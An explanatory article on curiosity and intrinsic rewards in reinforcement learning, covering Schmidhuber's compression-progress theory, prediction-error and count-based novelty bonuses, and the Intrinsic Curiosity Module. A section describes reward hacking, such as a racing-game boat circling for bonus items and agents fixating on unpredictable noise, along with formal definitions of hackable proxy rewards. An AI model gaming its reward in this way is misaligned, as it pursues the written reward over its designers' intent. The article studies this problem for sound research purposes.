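# Curiosity and creativity as reward signals for artificial agents

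## Rewards, exploration, and prediction as compression

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward usually measures success at a task chosen by a designer, such as scoring points in a game or giving a correct answer. A curiosity reward is instead given for encountering something new or surprising, or for learning something, whether or not this helps with any task. Researchers use curiosity rewards to make agents explore, and a few have proposed them as an explanation of why people explore. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), which summarises work that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began in 1990, makes the most ambitious proposal, that an agent should earn reward whenever it finds a way to store the record of its past in fewer bits. The reasons for this proposal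 depend on how agents learn from reward and why they often fail to.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as turning its wheels. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) places an internal state between observation and action. This state is a running summary of what the agent has seen. The agent updates it with each new observation, and the policy maps it to an action.

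The agent's objective is the expected sum of its future rewards. In Schmidhuber's notation, at time t the agent tries to maximise

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ],

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of the agent's life and h(≤t) is everything it has observed, done and received so far. The E stands for an expectation, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability, because the agent usually cannot know how the environment will respond. Since the objective is a sum, the agent will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Many algorithms also discount the future, multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ slightly below 1; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

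The learning algorithm treats the reward as a number, so it runs the same way whether that number comes from a game's score or from a computation inside the agent. Curiosity rewards are computed inside the agent, and they can therefore be used without changing the algorithm.

At first the agent does not know which actions yield reward, so it has to divide its time between actions that have been rewarded before (exploitation) and actions that might yield more (exploration). The usual compromise is a crude one called an ε-greedy policy. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε, such as 0.1, it picks an action at random. This works fairly well where rewards are frequent, because a random action will sometimes be rewarded, which raises its estimated value and leads the agent to repeat it.

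### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

Suppose a robot stands before a door with a combination of twenty moves. Each move is either left or right, one wrong move resets the lock, and the only reward is 1 point when the door opens. A robot that moves at random succeeds on each attempt with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that takes about twelve days, and a combination of thirty moves would take about thirty-four years.

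Worse, the agent learns nothing until it opens the door, a problem known as sparse reward. Every attempt before then earns 0, so an attempt with nineteen correct moves earns the same as one with none.

Researchers build test environments on the same pattern. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses BinaryChain, a chain of N steps where any mistake means failure and the only reward is at the end. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes (complete attempts) to find it. An ε-greedy agent does worse than a purely random one because its value estimates carry no useful information before the first reward, so acting on them only reduces how often it explores.

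Commercial games can pose the same problem. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) collects 50,000 runs of a random policy, of up to 500 steps each, in each of several environments and plots the distribution of total reward per run. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, nearly all the runs end with the same score, so an agent that starts from such runs has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

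Randomly perturbing the agent's choices, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls dithering, also ignores how much the agent already knows, so the agent keeps retrying actions that it has good reason to reject. Choosing each action for the information it yields immediately is not enough either. In their analysis, both approaches can require learning times that grow exponentially with the number of states. The door requires what they call deep exploration, in which the agent takes several unrewarding steps to reach a place where it can learn something.

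### Intrinsic reward beside external reward

Designers can help by adding rewards for intermediate progress, but then they must know in advance what progress looks like. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers can instead compute the extra reward from the agent's own learning or experience. This is called intrinsic reward, while the reward for the assigned task is called external reward. A simple intrinsic reward is a bonus that is large when the agent has seldom tried the chosen action in its current state.

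Schmidhuber writes total reward as r = g(r_ext, r_int), where r_ext is external reward, r_int is curiosity reward, and g is any function that maps two numbers to one. The simplest choice is the sum, r = r_ext + r_int. His examples of external reward are a penalty for bumping into a wall and a positive reward for reaching a goal set by a teacher. He counts reward as external if it comes from outside the brain, so the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day is external too, since it depends on temperature sensors in the rest of the body. If r_ext is always 0, the agent acts only on curiosity.

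Intrinsic reward lets the agent open the door in far fewer attempts. Suppose that the lock has a display, which the external reward ignores, showing how many correct moves it has registered, and give the agent 1 point whenever the display reaches a number that the agent has never seen before. The first correct move now earns a reward immediately. The agent repeats that move, since it must do so to reach the next unseen number, and then tries a second move. If that one fails, the other must be right. An agent that remembers its attempts perfectly fails at most once per stage, so it opens the door by the twenty-first attempt. Real learning algorithms need many repetitions to learn what a single attempt could teach.

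Intrinsic reward is not the only way to improve exploration. Osband and colleagues have the agent pick at random one of the value estimates that fit its experience so far and act on it, so that poorly understood actions sometimes look attractive. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a method that makes the agent's initial value estimates diverse solved a 17-step chain within 5,000 episodes. If each step offers two actions, such a chain has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible action sequences.

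Schmidhuber argues for building in an intrinsic reward for curiosity from the start, because an agent with a fixed amount of computation, in a world where external rewards are very rare, may not learn whether curiosity helps. In theory, a universal learning algorithm with enough computation would find this out by itself. He acknowledges that his argument assumes a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm, for instance by distracting the agent from its task.

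### A good predictor is a good compressor

Counting works for a lock with twenty stages, but a robot with a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice. For such agents, many curiosity rewards rely on a world model, the part of the agent that predicts or compresses its observations. Grouping prediction with compression in this way needs justification.

Schmidhuber starts with the easy case, in which a predictor gets most of a history right. One can then store only the observations it got wrong and when each occurred, and rerun the predictor to recover the rest. For example, a thousand observations of a lamp that is either on or off take 1,000 bits to store one by one. If the predictor errs on ten of them, storing the positions of those errors is enough. Ten bits can identify one position among a thousand, so the history shrinks to about 100 bits, plus the bits needed to store the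 predictor.

Most predictors give probabilities instead of flat forecasts. The rule is then that an event to which the predictor gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits:

| Probability given to the event | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 |

A single event can't be stored in 0.15 bits, but the fraction makes sense over a sequence, because the probabilities of successive events multiply and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A hundred events in a row, each with probability 0.9, have a joint probability of about 0.000027, which corresponds to 15.2 bits for the whole sequence.

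Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses a model's predictions to compress a sequence. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share as wide as its probability. The letter A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that interval among the possible second letters. I has probability 0.6 after an A and gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the encoder stores a binary number that lies inside the remaining interval. The more probable the sequence, the wider this interval is and the fewer binary digits are needed to specify a number in it. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the letters. The code is only a bit or two longer, for the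 entire sequence, than the ideal length given the model's probabilities.

Compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). Conversely, any lossless compression method implicitly defines a probability model of its data (*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, 2026). If adding the letter A to a text lengthens the compressed file by 1 bit and adding B lengthens it by 3, the compressor in effect gives A four times the probability of B.

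Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. These figures exclude the size of the model. A version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent, but if the compressed file includes the model's parameters, it is fourteen times the size of the original. Anyone who rewards an agent for compression therefore has to decide whether to count the size of the compressor.

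### Entropy and irreducible noise

Even a perfect model can compress observations only so far. Suppose a lamp is on nine times out of ten, each time independently of the last. A model with the correct odds uses 0.15 bits when the lamp is on and 3.32 bits when it is off, which averages 0.47 bits per observation. This average, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible events, is the entropy of the source. A model that still gives even odds uses one bit each time, so learning the true odds saves about 530 bits over a thousand observations. An overconfident model that gives a 0.99 probability that the lamp is on uses 0.68 bits on average. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) states the general result that expected code length falls as the model approaches the true distribution and reaches its minimum, the entropy, when the two coincide.

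The unpredictability that remains at that minimum is irreducible noise, which learning cannot remove. Random data consists entirely of such noise. Delétang and colleagues tested compressors on a gigabyte of it, and none made it smaller. Gzip left it at 100 per cent of its original size, and Llama 2 increased it to 103 per cent.

An agent can find it hard to distinguish noise from its own ignorance. A surprise of 3.32 bits may be the first sign of a pattern that its world model has not yet learned, or it may be the one lamp in ten that is dark, from a source that the model already predicts as well as possible. An agent rewarded simply for surprise can keep earning reward from noise indefinitely, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

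### Reward hacking and the intended goal

Such an agent is reward hacking: it collects the reward as written without doing what its designers meant to encourage. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles to pick up bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea by comparing a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy total while lowering the true one. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal worth. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much. If the proxy rewards cleaning the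 attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable under this definition only when one of the two is constant. Almost all pairs are therefore hackable, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) rightly notes that hackability leaves open whether the policy an agent learns is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines how the harm arises. Optimising the proxy can break its correlation with the true reward, and the agent may end up with a worse policy than the one it started from.

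To keep an agent to its intended goal, designers must arrange its rewards and training so that what it learns serves their purpose, including in situations they did not foresee. With an external reward, the difficulty is mainly in describing the task accurately, whereas a pure curiosity reward does not describe the task at all. An agent with only a curiosity reward opens a door because it has not seen what the door looks like open, and once it has, it gets no reward for opening the door again. If the designers wanted the door open every morning, there would have to be something new behind it each day, or they would have to add an external reward large enough to outweigh the novelty available elsewhere.

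## Reward for compression progress

In Schmidhuber's theory, a curious agent contains two learners. A compressor keeps shortening the record of everything the agent has seen and done, and a controller chooses the agent's actions. *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010) uses the compressor's learning progress as the controller's reward. The agent gets no reward for opening a familiar door, because the sight no longer helps its compressor improve.

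Schmidhuber arrived at this general form after building cruder systems, which from 1990 onwards rewarded prediction error, improvement in prediction, changes in belief and success in bets between two programs. *Driven by Compression Progress* reduces the theory to four instructions. The agent should store its whole history, keep improving its compression of that history, treat the number of bits saved as reward, and choose actions that maximize this reward. These instructions fix the objective but let the designer choose the compressor and the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

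### The stored history and its compressor

The agent never deletes any part of its history h(≤t). Schmidhuber calls this data "holy" because it is the basis of everything the agent can know about the world. With a complete record, the agent may also later find rules in data that looked random when the agent recorded it.

Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a raw record of a lifetime's sensory input. A life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and a brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. If half the synapses store raw data at 6 bits each, they hold 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 100,000 bits for every second of life. This is roughly the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution. The estimate concerns only capacity and is not evidence that brains keep such a record.

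The compressor works in a separate, usually smaller part of memory. It can be as simple as a linear formula that predicts the next observation from the last one and the current action, or as powerful as a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It can use any regularity in the data. For example, most frames of a film resemble the frame before, so a compressor can store only the changes. A network that has compressed many faces may form an internal prototype and store each new face as deviations from it.

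The regularities an agent can discover depend on its compressor. The digits of π look random to a statistical predictor because each short sequence of digits appears, as far as anyone has checked, about as often as it would by chance. An agent with such a predictor would earn no reward from studying π. But a short program can compute all the digits, so an agent that searched through possible programs might earn a great deal.

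### The cost of a compressor

To reward improvement, the agent needs a score for a compressor p on a history h. Schmidhuber writes this score as C(p, h), where lower is better. One candidate is the sum of the squared prediction errors over the whole history. But a program that merely stored the history would make no errors, so it would get a perfect score without finding any regularity.

He therefore prefers to measure length:

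C(p, h(≤t)) = l(p),

where l(p) is the number of bits in the program p. Since p must reproduce the history exactly, it has to include corrections for whatever its predictor gets wrong. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, accordingly defines the cost as the bits needed to specify the predictor plus the bits needed to specify the deviations from its predictions. If a predictor memorises a thousand coin tosses, the corrections shrink by 1,000 bits and the predictor grows by about as much, so the total does not fall. Under this definition the size of the compressor counts, which would have ruled out the good score that Llama 2 achieved on Wikipedia without its parameters. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, keep this requirement and point out that other measures of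 learning progress usually ignore model size.

Length alone ignores how long the program takes to run. A second version of the cost adds the running time τ:

C(p, h(≤t)) = l(p) + log τ(p, h(≤t)).

With base-2 logarithms, saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. Suppose one program takes 500 bits and a million steps to reproduce the history, and another takes 495 bits and a billion steps. The logarithms of the running times are about 20 and 30, so the totals are 520 and 525, and the longer program is preferred because its total is lower. Under this version, an agent can also earn reward by finding a faster way to compute what it could already compress.

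Neither measure can fall indefinitely. The limit for l(p) is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general method can find that program, but the reward does not require it, because it depends only on the improvements that the agent's own compressor makes. If a pattern is too hard for that compressor, the controller gets no reward for it and learns to direct its effort elsewhere.

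### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define two words from aesthetics. For an observer O at time t, the beauty of some data D depends on how briefly the observer can describe it:

B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits O needs at time t to encode D).

Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t.

*Driven by Compression Progress* omits a minus sign when it makes beauty proportional to the number of bits needed to encode an observation. Taken literally, the formula would make a screen of static more beautiful than any face, and it would make interestingness negative whenever compression improved. Schmidhuber argues the opposite in the surrounding text, where he calls a face close to the observer's prototype more beautiful because it needs few extra bits. His 2010 paper uses the "negative number of bits".

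Both definitions depend on the observer. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of mathematicians who find beauty in a proof that is short in the formal language they use. A mathematician can find such a proof beautiful for life, but it is interesting only while they are still discovering why it is so short.

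### Computing the reward

In the derivative, D stays fixed while the observer changes. A program that works in discrete steps does the same by comparing two versions of the compressor:

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)),

or, more briefly, r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h). The theory allows other functions of the two costs, but subtraction is the most obvious choice and gives a reward in bits.

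Take a record of 1,000 symbols from the lamp that is on nine times out of ten, and suppose that it was on exactly 900 times. A compressor that begins with even odds needs 1,000 bits. As it learns, the cost falls:

| Probability given to "on" | Cost of the record in bits | Reward on reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.7 | 637 | 363 |
| 0.8 | 522 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 53 |

The rewards add up to 531 bits, after which the agent earns nothing more from the lamp. The table omits the few bits needed to state the probability. If training overshoots and the compressor's probability moves to 0.95, the encoded record grows to 499 bits and the reward is −30. For a fixed record, the total reward depends only on the first and last compressors, so it is the same whether the agent learns in one step or twenty.

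The reward depends on how much of the history a lesson applies to. With 2,000 symbols from the same lamp, learning the correct odds saves 1,062 bits. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, which can be written as a short piece of code that shortens the record of every falling object. He reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving of this kind.

An agent can make compression progress by finding a regularity in data it already has, or by acting to obtain new data and then learning to compress it.

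### Testing both compressors on the same history

The formula applies the old and new compressors to the same history, including the latest observation. The old compressor has learned only from the data up to time t, while the new one has also learned from what came next. If the agent instead compared the old compressor's performance on the old history with the new compressor's performance on the longer one, the difference would reflect changes in the data as well as changes in the compressor.

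Comparing compressed sizes across different histories can make the reward too low or too high. A longer history usually takes more bits, so an agent that compared total sizes would often lose reward just for continuing to observe, even while its compressor improved. Averaging the bits per symbol does not fix the problem. Suppose the agent has watched white noise for 1,000 symbols, at one bit each, and then spends 1,000 symbols in a dark room that it can already predict almost perfectly. The average falls from 1 bit to about 0.5, although the compressor has learned nothing. An agent rewarded for that fall would learn to alternate between noise and darkness. If the compressors from before and after the dark room both process all 2,000 symbols, each needs about 1,000 bits and the reward is zero.

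### The asynchronous algorithm

The compressor takes time to process the whole history, and the agent must keep acting in the meantime, so Schmidhuber runs the controller and the compressor as separate loops. At each step the controller uses the history to choose an action, receives the next observation, and checks whether the compressor loop has produced a reward. If it has not, the curiosity reward for that step is zero. The controller's learning algorithm then updates the policy.

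The compressor loop runs more slowly:

1. Take the current compressor as p_old and the history so far as h_old.
2. Run p_old on h_old to obtain C(p_old, h_old).
3. Train on h_old to produce a new compressor, p_new. Training can get stuck, so p_new may not be the best compressor available.
4. Run p_new on h_old to obtain C(p_new, h_old).
5. Give the controller the difference between the two costs as reward, then return to the first step with p_new as the current compressor.

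The first evaluation, the training and the second evaluation may each take many steps of the agent's life, and Schmidhuber suggests that some of this work could happen during periods of "sleep". The computation needed for one evaluation grows in proportion to the length of the history. An agent that lived for a million steps and evaluated one compressor on its full history after each step would need about 500 billion predictions. The systems he and his colleagues built used only parts of the history, and he lists measuring progress accurately with little computation among the unsolved problems.

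### Delayed and fading rewards

Suppose the compressor loop copies the history at step 10,000. If the two evaluations take 500 steps each and training takes 4,000, the reward arrives at step 15,000. By then the controller has taken another 5,000 actions, none of which contributed to the data behind the reward. The useful actions lie somewhere in the first 10,000 steps, so a learning algorithm that gives most credit to recent actions will reinforce the wrong ones. Discounting makes this worse, since with γ = 0.99 a reward 5,000 steps away has practically no value. Schmidhuber advises avoiding discounting where possible. He also suggests giving the controller an input that marks when an evaluation begins, so it has some chance of connecting the reward with its cause.

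The rewards also disappear as the agent earns them. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate an action's value from the rewards that followed it in the past, which works when the action keeps bringing similar rewards. Suppose an agent has come to expect 531 bits from visiting the lamp, and after each visit moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Once there is nothing left to learn from the lamp, the estimate takes 38 more visits to drop below 10 bits. A good controller would predict the decline. Schmidhuber notes that traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to behave optimally here, though they may still work well enough in particular applications.

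A controller can learn from fading rewards if it learns which kinds of things lead to progress. In his example, each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. No single box brings reward for long, but the rule "open the next unopened red box" keeps working until the red boxes run out.

Another difficulty, Herrmann and Schmidhuber note, is that the agent must learn from a set of data to find out how much progress the data offers, and training on everything to decide what to train on is impractical. Each measurement may require a full training run, and when a compressor learns from large batches, it is hard to tell which items helped. They propose that the agent predict future progress from the course of past progress.

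Their mathematical model is a search through increasingly complex descriptions of a string of bits. The total number of bits needed to encode the string drops whenever the search reaches a description that captures a new regularity. Let m be the complexity, in bits, at which the last drop occurred, and t the complexity the search has now reached. For strings drawn from two standard theoretical distributions, they prove that the probability of another drop is about 2^−(t−m), up to a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each additional bit of complexity searched without a drop therefore roughly halves the chance of another. The size of earlier drops hardly matters in this model, whereas many practical systems choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

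Expected progress also depends on the distribution the strings come from. One distribution corresponds to typing strings at random, and a second to typing programs at random and collecting their outputs. If 100 bits of possible savings remain, expected progress is about 2,500 times as large under the second as under the first. Under a third distribution, which also penalises programs for running slowly, almost no further progress can be expected in theory.

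Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the idea by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in the first, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew. This supports the general trend, but the programs were tiny, at most 25 bits long in one of the systems, and a robot's camera images may behave differently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that weather and living things have regularities at many levels, so a long record of discoveries there would be a better sign of more to come.

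### The dark room and white noise

Schmidhuber tests his definition on two places where a curious agent should not stay. In a dark room the image never changes, and in front of a screen of white noise it changes unpredictably. The table adds the lamp for comparison and is based on a compressor that starts with even odds in each case.

| Source of 1,000 binary symbols | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress | Bits for 1,000 further symbols |
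|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1,000 | about 0 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Lamp, on 90 per cent of the time | 1,000 | 469 | 531 | 469 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last column shows why he rejects two simpler rewards. A reward for surprise leads to the noisy-TV problem, and a reward for having a highly compressible history would keep the agent in the dark room. Compression progress gives neither the noisy TV nor the dark room a lasting advantage. An agent with an untrained compressor earns more from the dark room than from the lamp, but only once, and an agent that has already learned that still images stay still would earn next to nothing there.

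The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed a theory in which agents act to reduce prediction error. They acknowledged the objection that such an agent should stay in a dark, silent room. Schmidhuber uses this case to distinguish his theory from theirs, replying that his own agent would leave as soon as the room became predictable, to find something new to learn. The room would then give no reward, but the agent would have a reason to leave only if its controller expected progress elsewhere.

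Whether data counts as noise depends on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into a part that an observer with limited computation can learn, called epiplexity, and a part that remains unpredictable to that observer. A plain colour gradient contains little of either. Pictures of animals contain a lot of learnable information, but if their pixels are shuffled, almost all the information is unpredictable. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but without its secret starting value, no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish its output from true noise. Schmidhuber's agent would be right, given its limits, to give up on such output as it does on static.

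A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. This estimate can differ greatly from compression progress. A fast learner finds the lamp's odds within a few dozen symbols, so the area is only a few bits, but knowing those odds saves 531 bits over the whole record. Schmidhuber's reward therefore favours simple rules that apply widely, even when they take little learning.

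### Optimal curiosity

For a given compressor and no external reward, Schmidhuber defines optimal curiosity as choosing the actions that maximise u(t), the expected sum of future intrinsic rewards r_int. An agent following this rule would accept a long stretch without progress if it led to a large discovery. The expectation depends on how the world works, which the agent does not know.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, deals with this by considering every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives each one a weight, updates its predictions as observations arrive, and picks the first action of the sequence with the highest expected total reward. With r_int as the reward, AIXI would be an ideally curious agent, but it would need unlimited computation because there are infinitely many environments. Hutter's computable variant can still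 be slower than necessary by an enormous constant factor.

*Gödel Machines* takes computation time into account. A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code and the quantity it should maximise, which here would be the expected curiosity reward. It replaces part of its code only after proving that the change is useful and that making it now is better than searching longer for another. It therefore cannot make helpful changes that have no proof within the system.

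Schmidhuber treats both designs as standards for comparison. Neither specifies how an agent limited to, say, 10 trillion operations per second should allocate those operations, so he uses approximations for this practical problem.

### Why build curiosity in

Limited computation is also Schmidhuber's reason for building in a curiosity reward instead of leaving the agent to discover whether curiosity is useful. In both the 2007 paper and *Driven by Compression Progress*, he sets aside the possibility that curiosity can harm the agent.

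By 2010, Schmidhuber had reported that curiosity rewards helped agents collect external reward faster in several experiments with the systems of the 1990s and early 2000s. He also conceded that someone can always design an environment in which an attraction to regularities makes the agent do worse.

An agent might be placed in a corridor with food at one end and, at the other, a long series of puzzles, each slightly harder than the last. If the agent simply adds its two rewards together, and food gives 1 point while a solved puzzle saves 500 bits, it will keep solving puzzles until it starves. The designer could give food a larger weight, since the theory allows any function g to combine the two rewards, but it doesn't specify how large that weight should be.

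## Reward for prediction error and novelty

Measuring compression progress takes a lot of computation. Researchers who wanted curious agents to play video games for billions of frames needed a reward they could calculate quickly at each step, and most of them used either the world model's latest error or the rarity of the latest observation. Most of the problems with these rewards arise because neither measures whether the agent has learned anything.

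### Schmidhuber's 1990 system

In the earliest such agent, the controller and the world model are both recurrent neural networks. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, describes a contest over a single number. The world model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the controller receives the error as reward and learns to increase it. With squared error, the reward is

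r_int(t+1) = ‖x̂(t+1) − x(t+1)‖²,

where x̂ is the forecast and x is the observation.

Because the world model is a neural network, a program can calculate how a slightly different action would have changed the model's output and adjust the controller accordingly, so the controller does not have to rely on trial and error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an implementation in which the world model has an extra output that estimates its own error, and the controller learns actions that raise this estimate.

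Suppose the agent pushes a ball for the first time. Its prediction is wrong, so it gets a reward and pushes again. Each push also trains its world model, so the error and the reward shrink. Schmidhuber called this decline boredom. Eventually the agent can get more reward from doing something else, so it stops pushing the ball.

The design assumes that the agent can learn to eliminate its errors, which Schmidhuber later described as an implicit and optimistic assumption. By 1991 he had seen that the design fails for irreducible noise and for learnable but difficult patterns. The error on a difficult pattern stays high for a long time, so the controller may pursue the hardest material when it would learn more from easier material. He therefore switched to rewarding learning progress.

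Schmidhuber also argues that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, are a special case of the 1990 system. In each trial, the controller's one action is to output an image, and the only observation is whether that image belongs to a given collection. The world model predicts this observation, and the controller earns reward when the prediction is wrong, so it learns to produce images that look as if they belong. The same image always gets the same result, so the controller cannot keep earning reward from randomness in the environment.

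### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

A simpler approach is to count. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from an established algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of taking action a in state x:

bonus = β / √N(x, a).

In the bonus β/√N, N is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The formula uses a square root because the typical error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty about the action's outcome. For small sets of states, theorists can prove a limit on how far such an agent will fall short of the best policy. They have also proved that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N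 cannot give this guarantee, because the agent then explores too little.

A count-based novelty bonus has some protection from noise because it does not depend on predicting what comes next. If an agent watches repeated coin tosses, its counts for heads and tails soon grow high and the bonus fades, even though each toss remains unpredictable.

For agents that almost never see exactly the same image twice, Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they compute from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible image on the basis of those seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of image x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were keeping a tally, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ images in total, these probabilities would be

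ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a density model assigns an image a probability of 0.01. If training on the image once more raises this to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 0.01099, the pseudo-count is 10, because a model already trained on ten similar images changes less when trained on another. When the density model just counts how often each image has appeared, the pseudo-count equals the real count.

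The formula is closely related to compression. When the model learns from x, the code length of x falls by log ρ′ − log ρ. Bellemare and colleagues call this reduction prediction gain and describe it as a variant of compression progress. Prediction gain counts only the reduction for the newest image, whereas Schmidhuber's reward counts the reduction over the entire history. Bellemare and colleagues prove that prediction gain is never larger than 1/N̂. As a bonus it would shrink too fast for the theoretical guarantee, so they use 1/√N̂ instead.

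The first test of the pseudo-count used Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then repeated both. By the end it had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero on the first arrival. It was only a fraction of the real count, but on average grew in proportion to that count, even though the cars were in different positions each time.

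The main test used five Atari games that ε-greedy agents explore poorly. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is an image's pseudo-count, so a completely new image earned 0.5 and one with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05. The hardest game was Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most earlier agents scored close to zero on it. With the bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million.

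How well this works depends on which images the density model treats as similar, a question Bellemare and colleagues leave open. The model must also never assign an image a lower probability after training on it again. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time, because one that kept adjusting strongly to familiar images would make them look new.

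### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The designer of a prediction-error reward must choose what the agent predicts. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the usual version as the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. For an agent with a camera, that state may be an image, and most of its pixels may have nothing to do with the agent. Leaves moving in the wind are hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch them.

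Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to filter out such details. An encoder φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network, the inverse model, takes the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder to improve this prediction favours features that reveal the effects of actions, such as the agent's position. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so representing them doesn't help predict the action.

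A third network, the forward model, then predicts the next image's features from the current features and the action. The reward is its error,

r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

In a three-dimensional maze built in the game Doom, Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with static. The agent still learned to reach the goal, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no external reward learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level.

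### Agents with no external reward

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues, tested this kind of reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received only the forward model's error as a reward, not the game score. The study also compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels worked poorly, but the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights were enough for many games. Features from an inverse model transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

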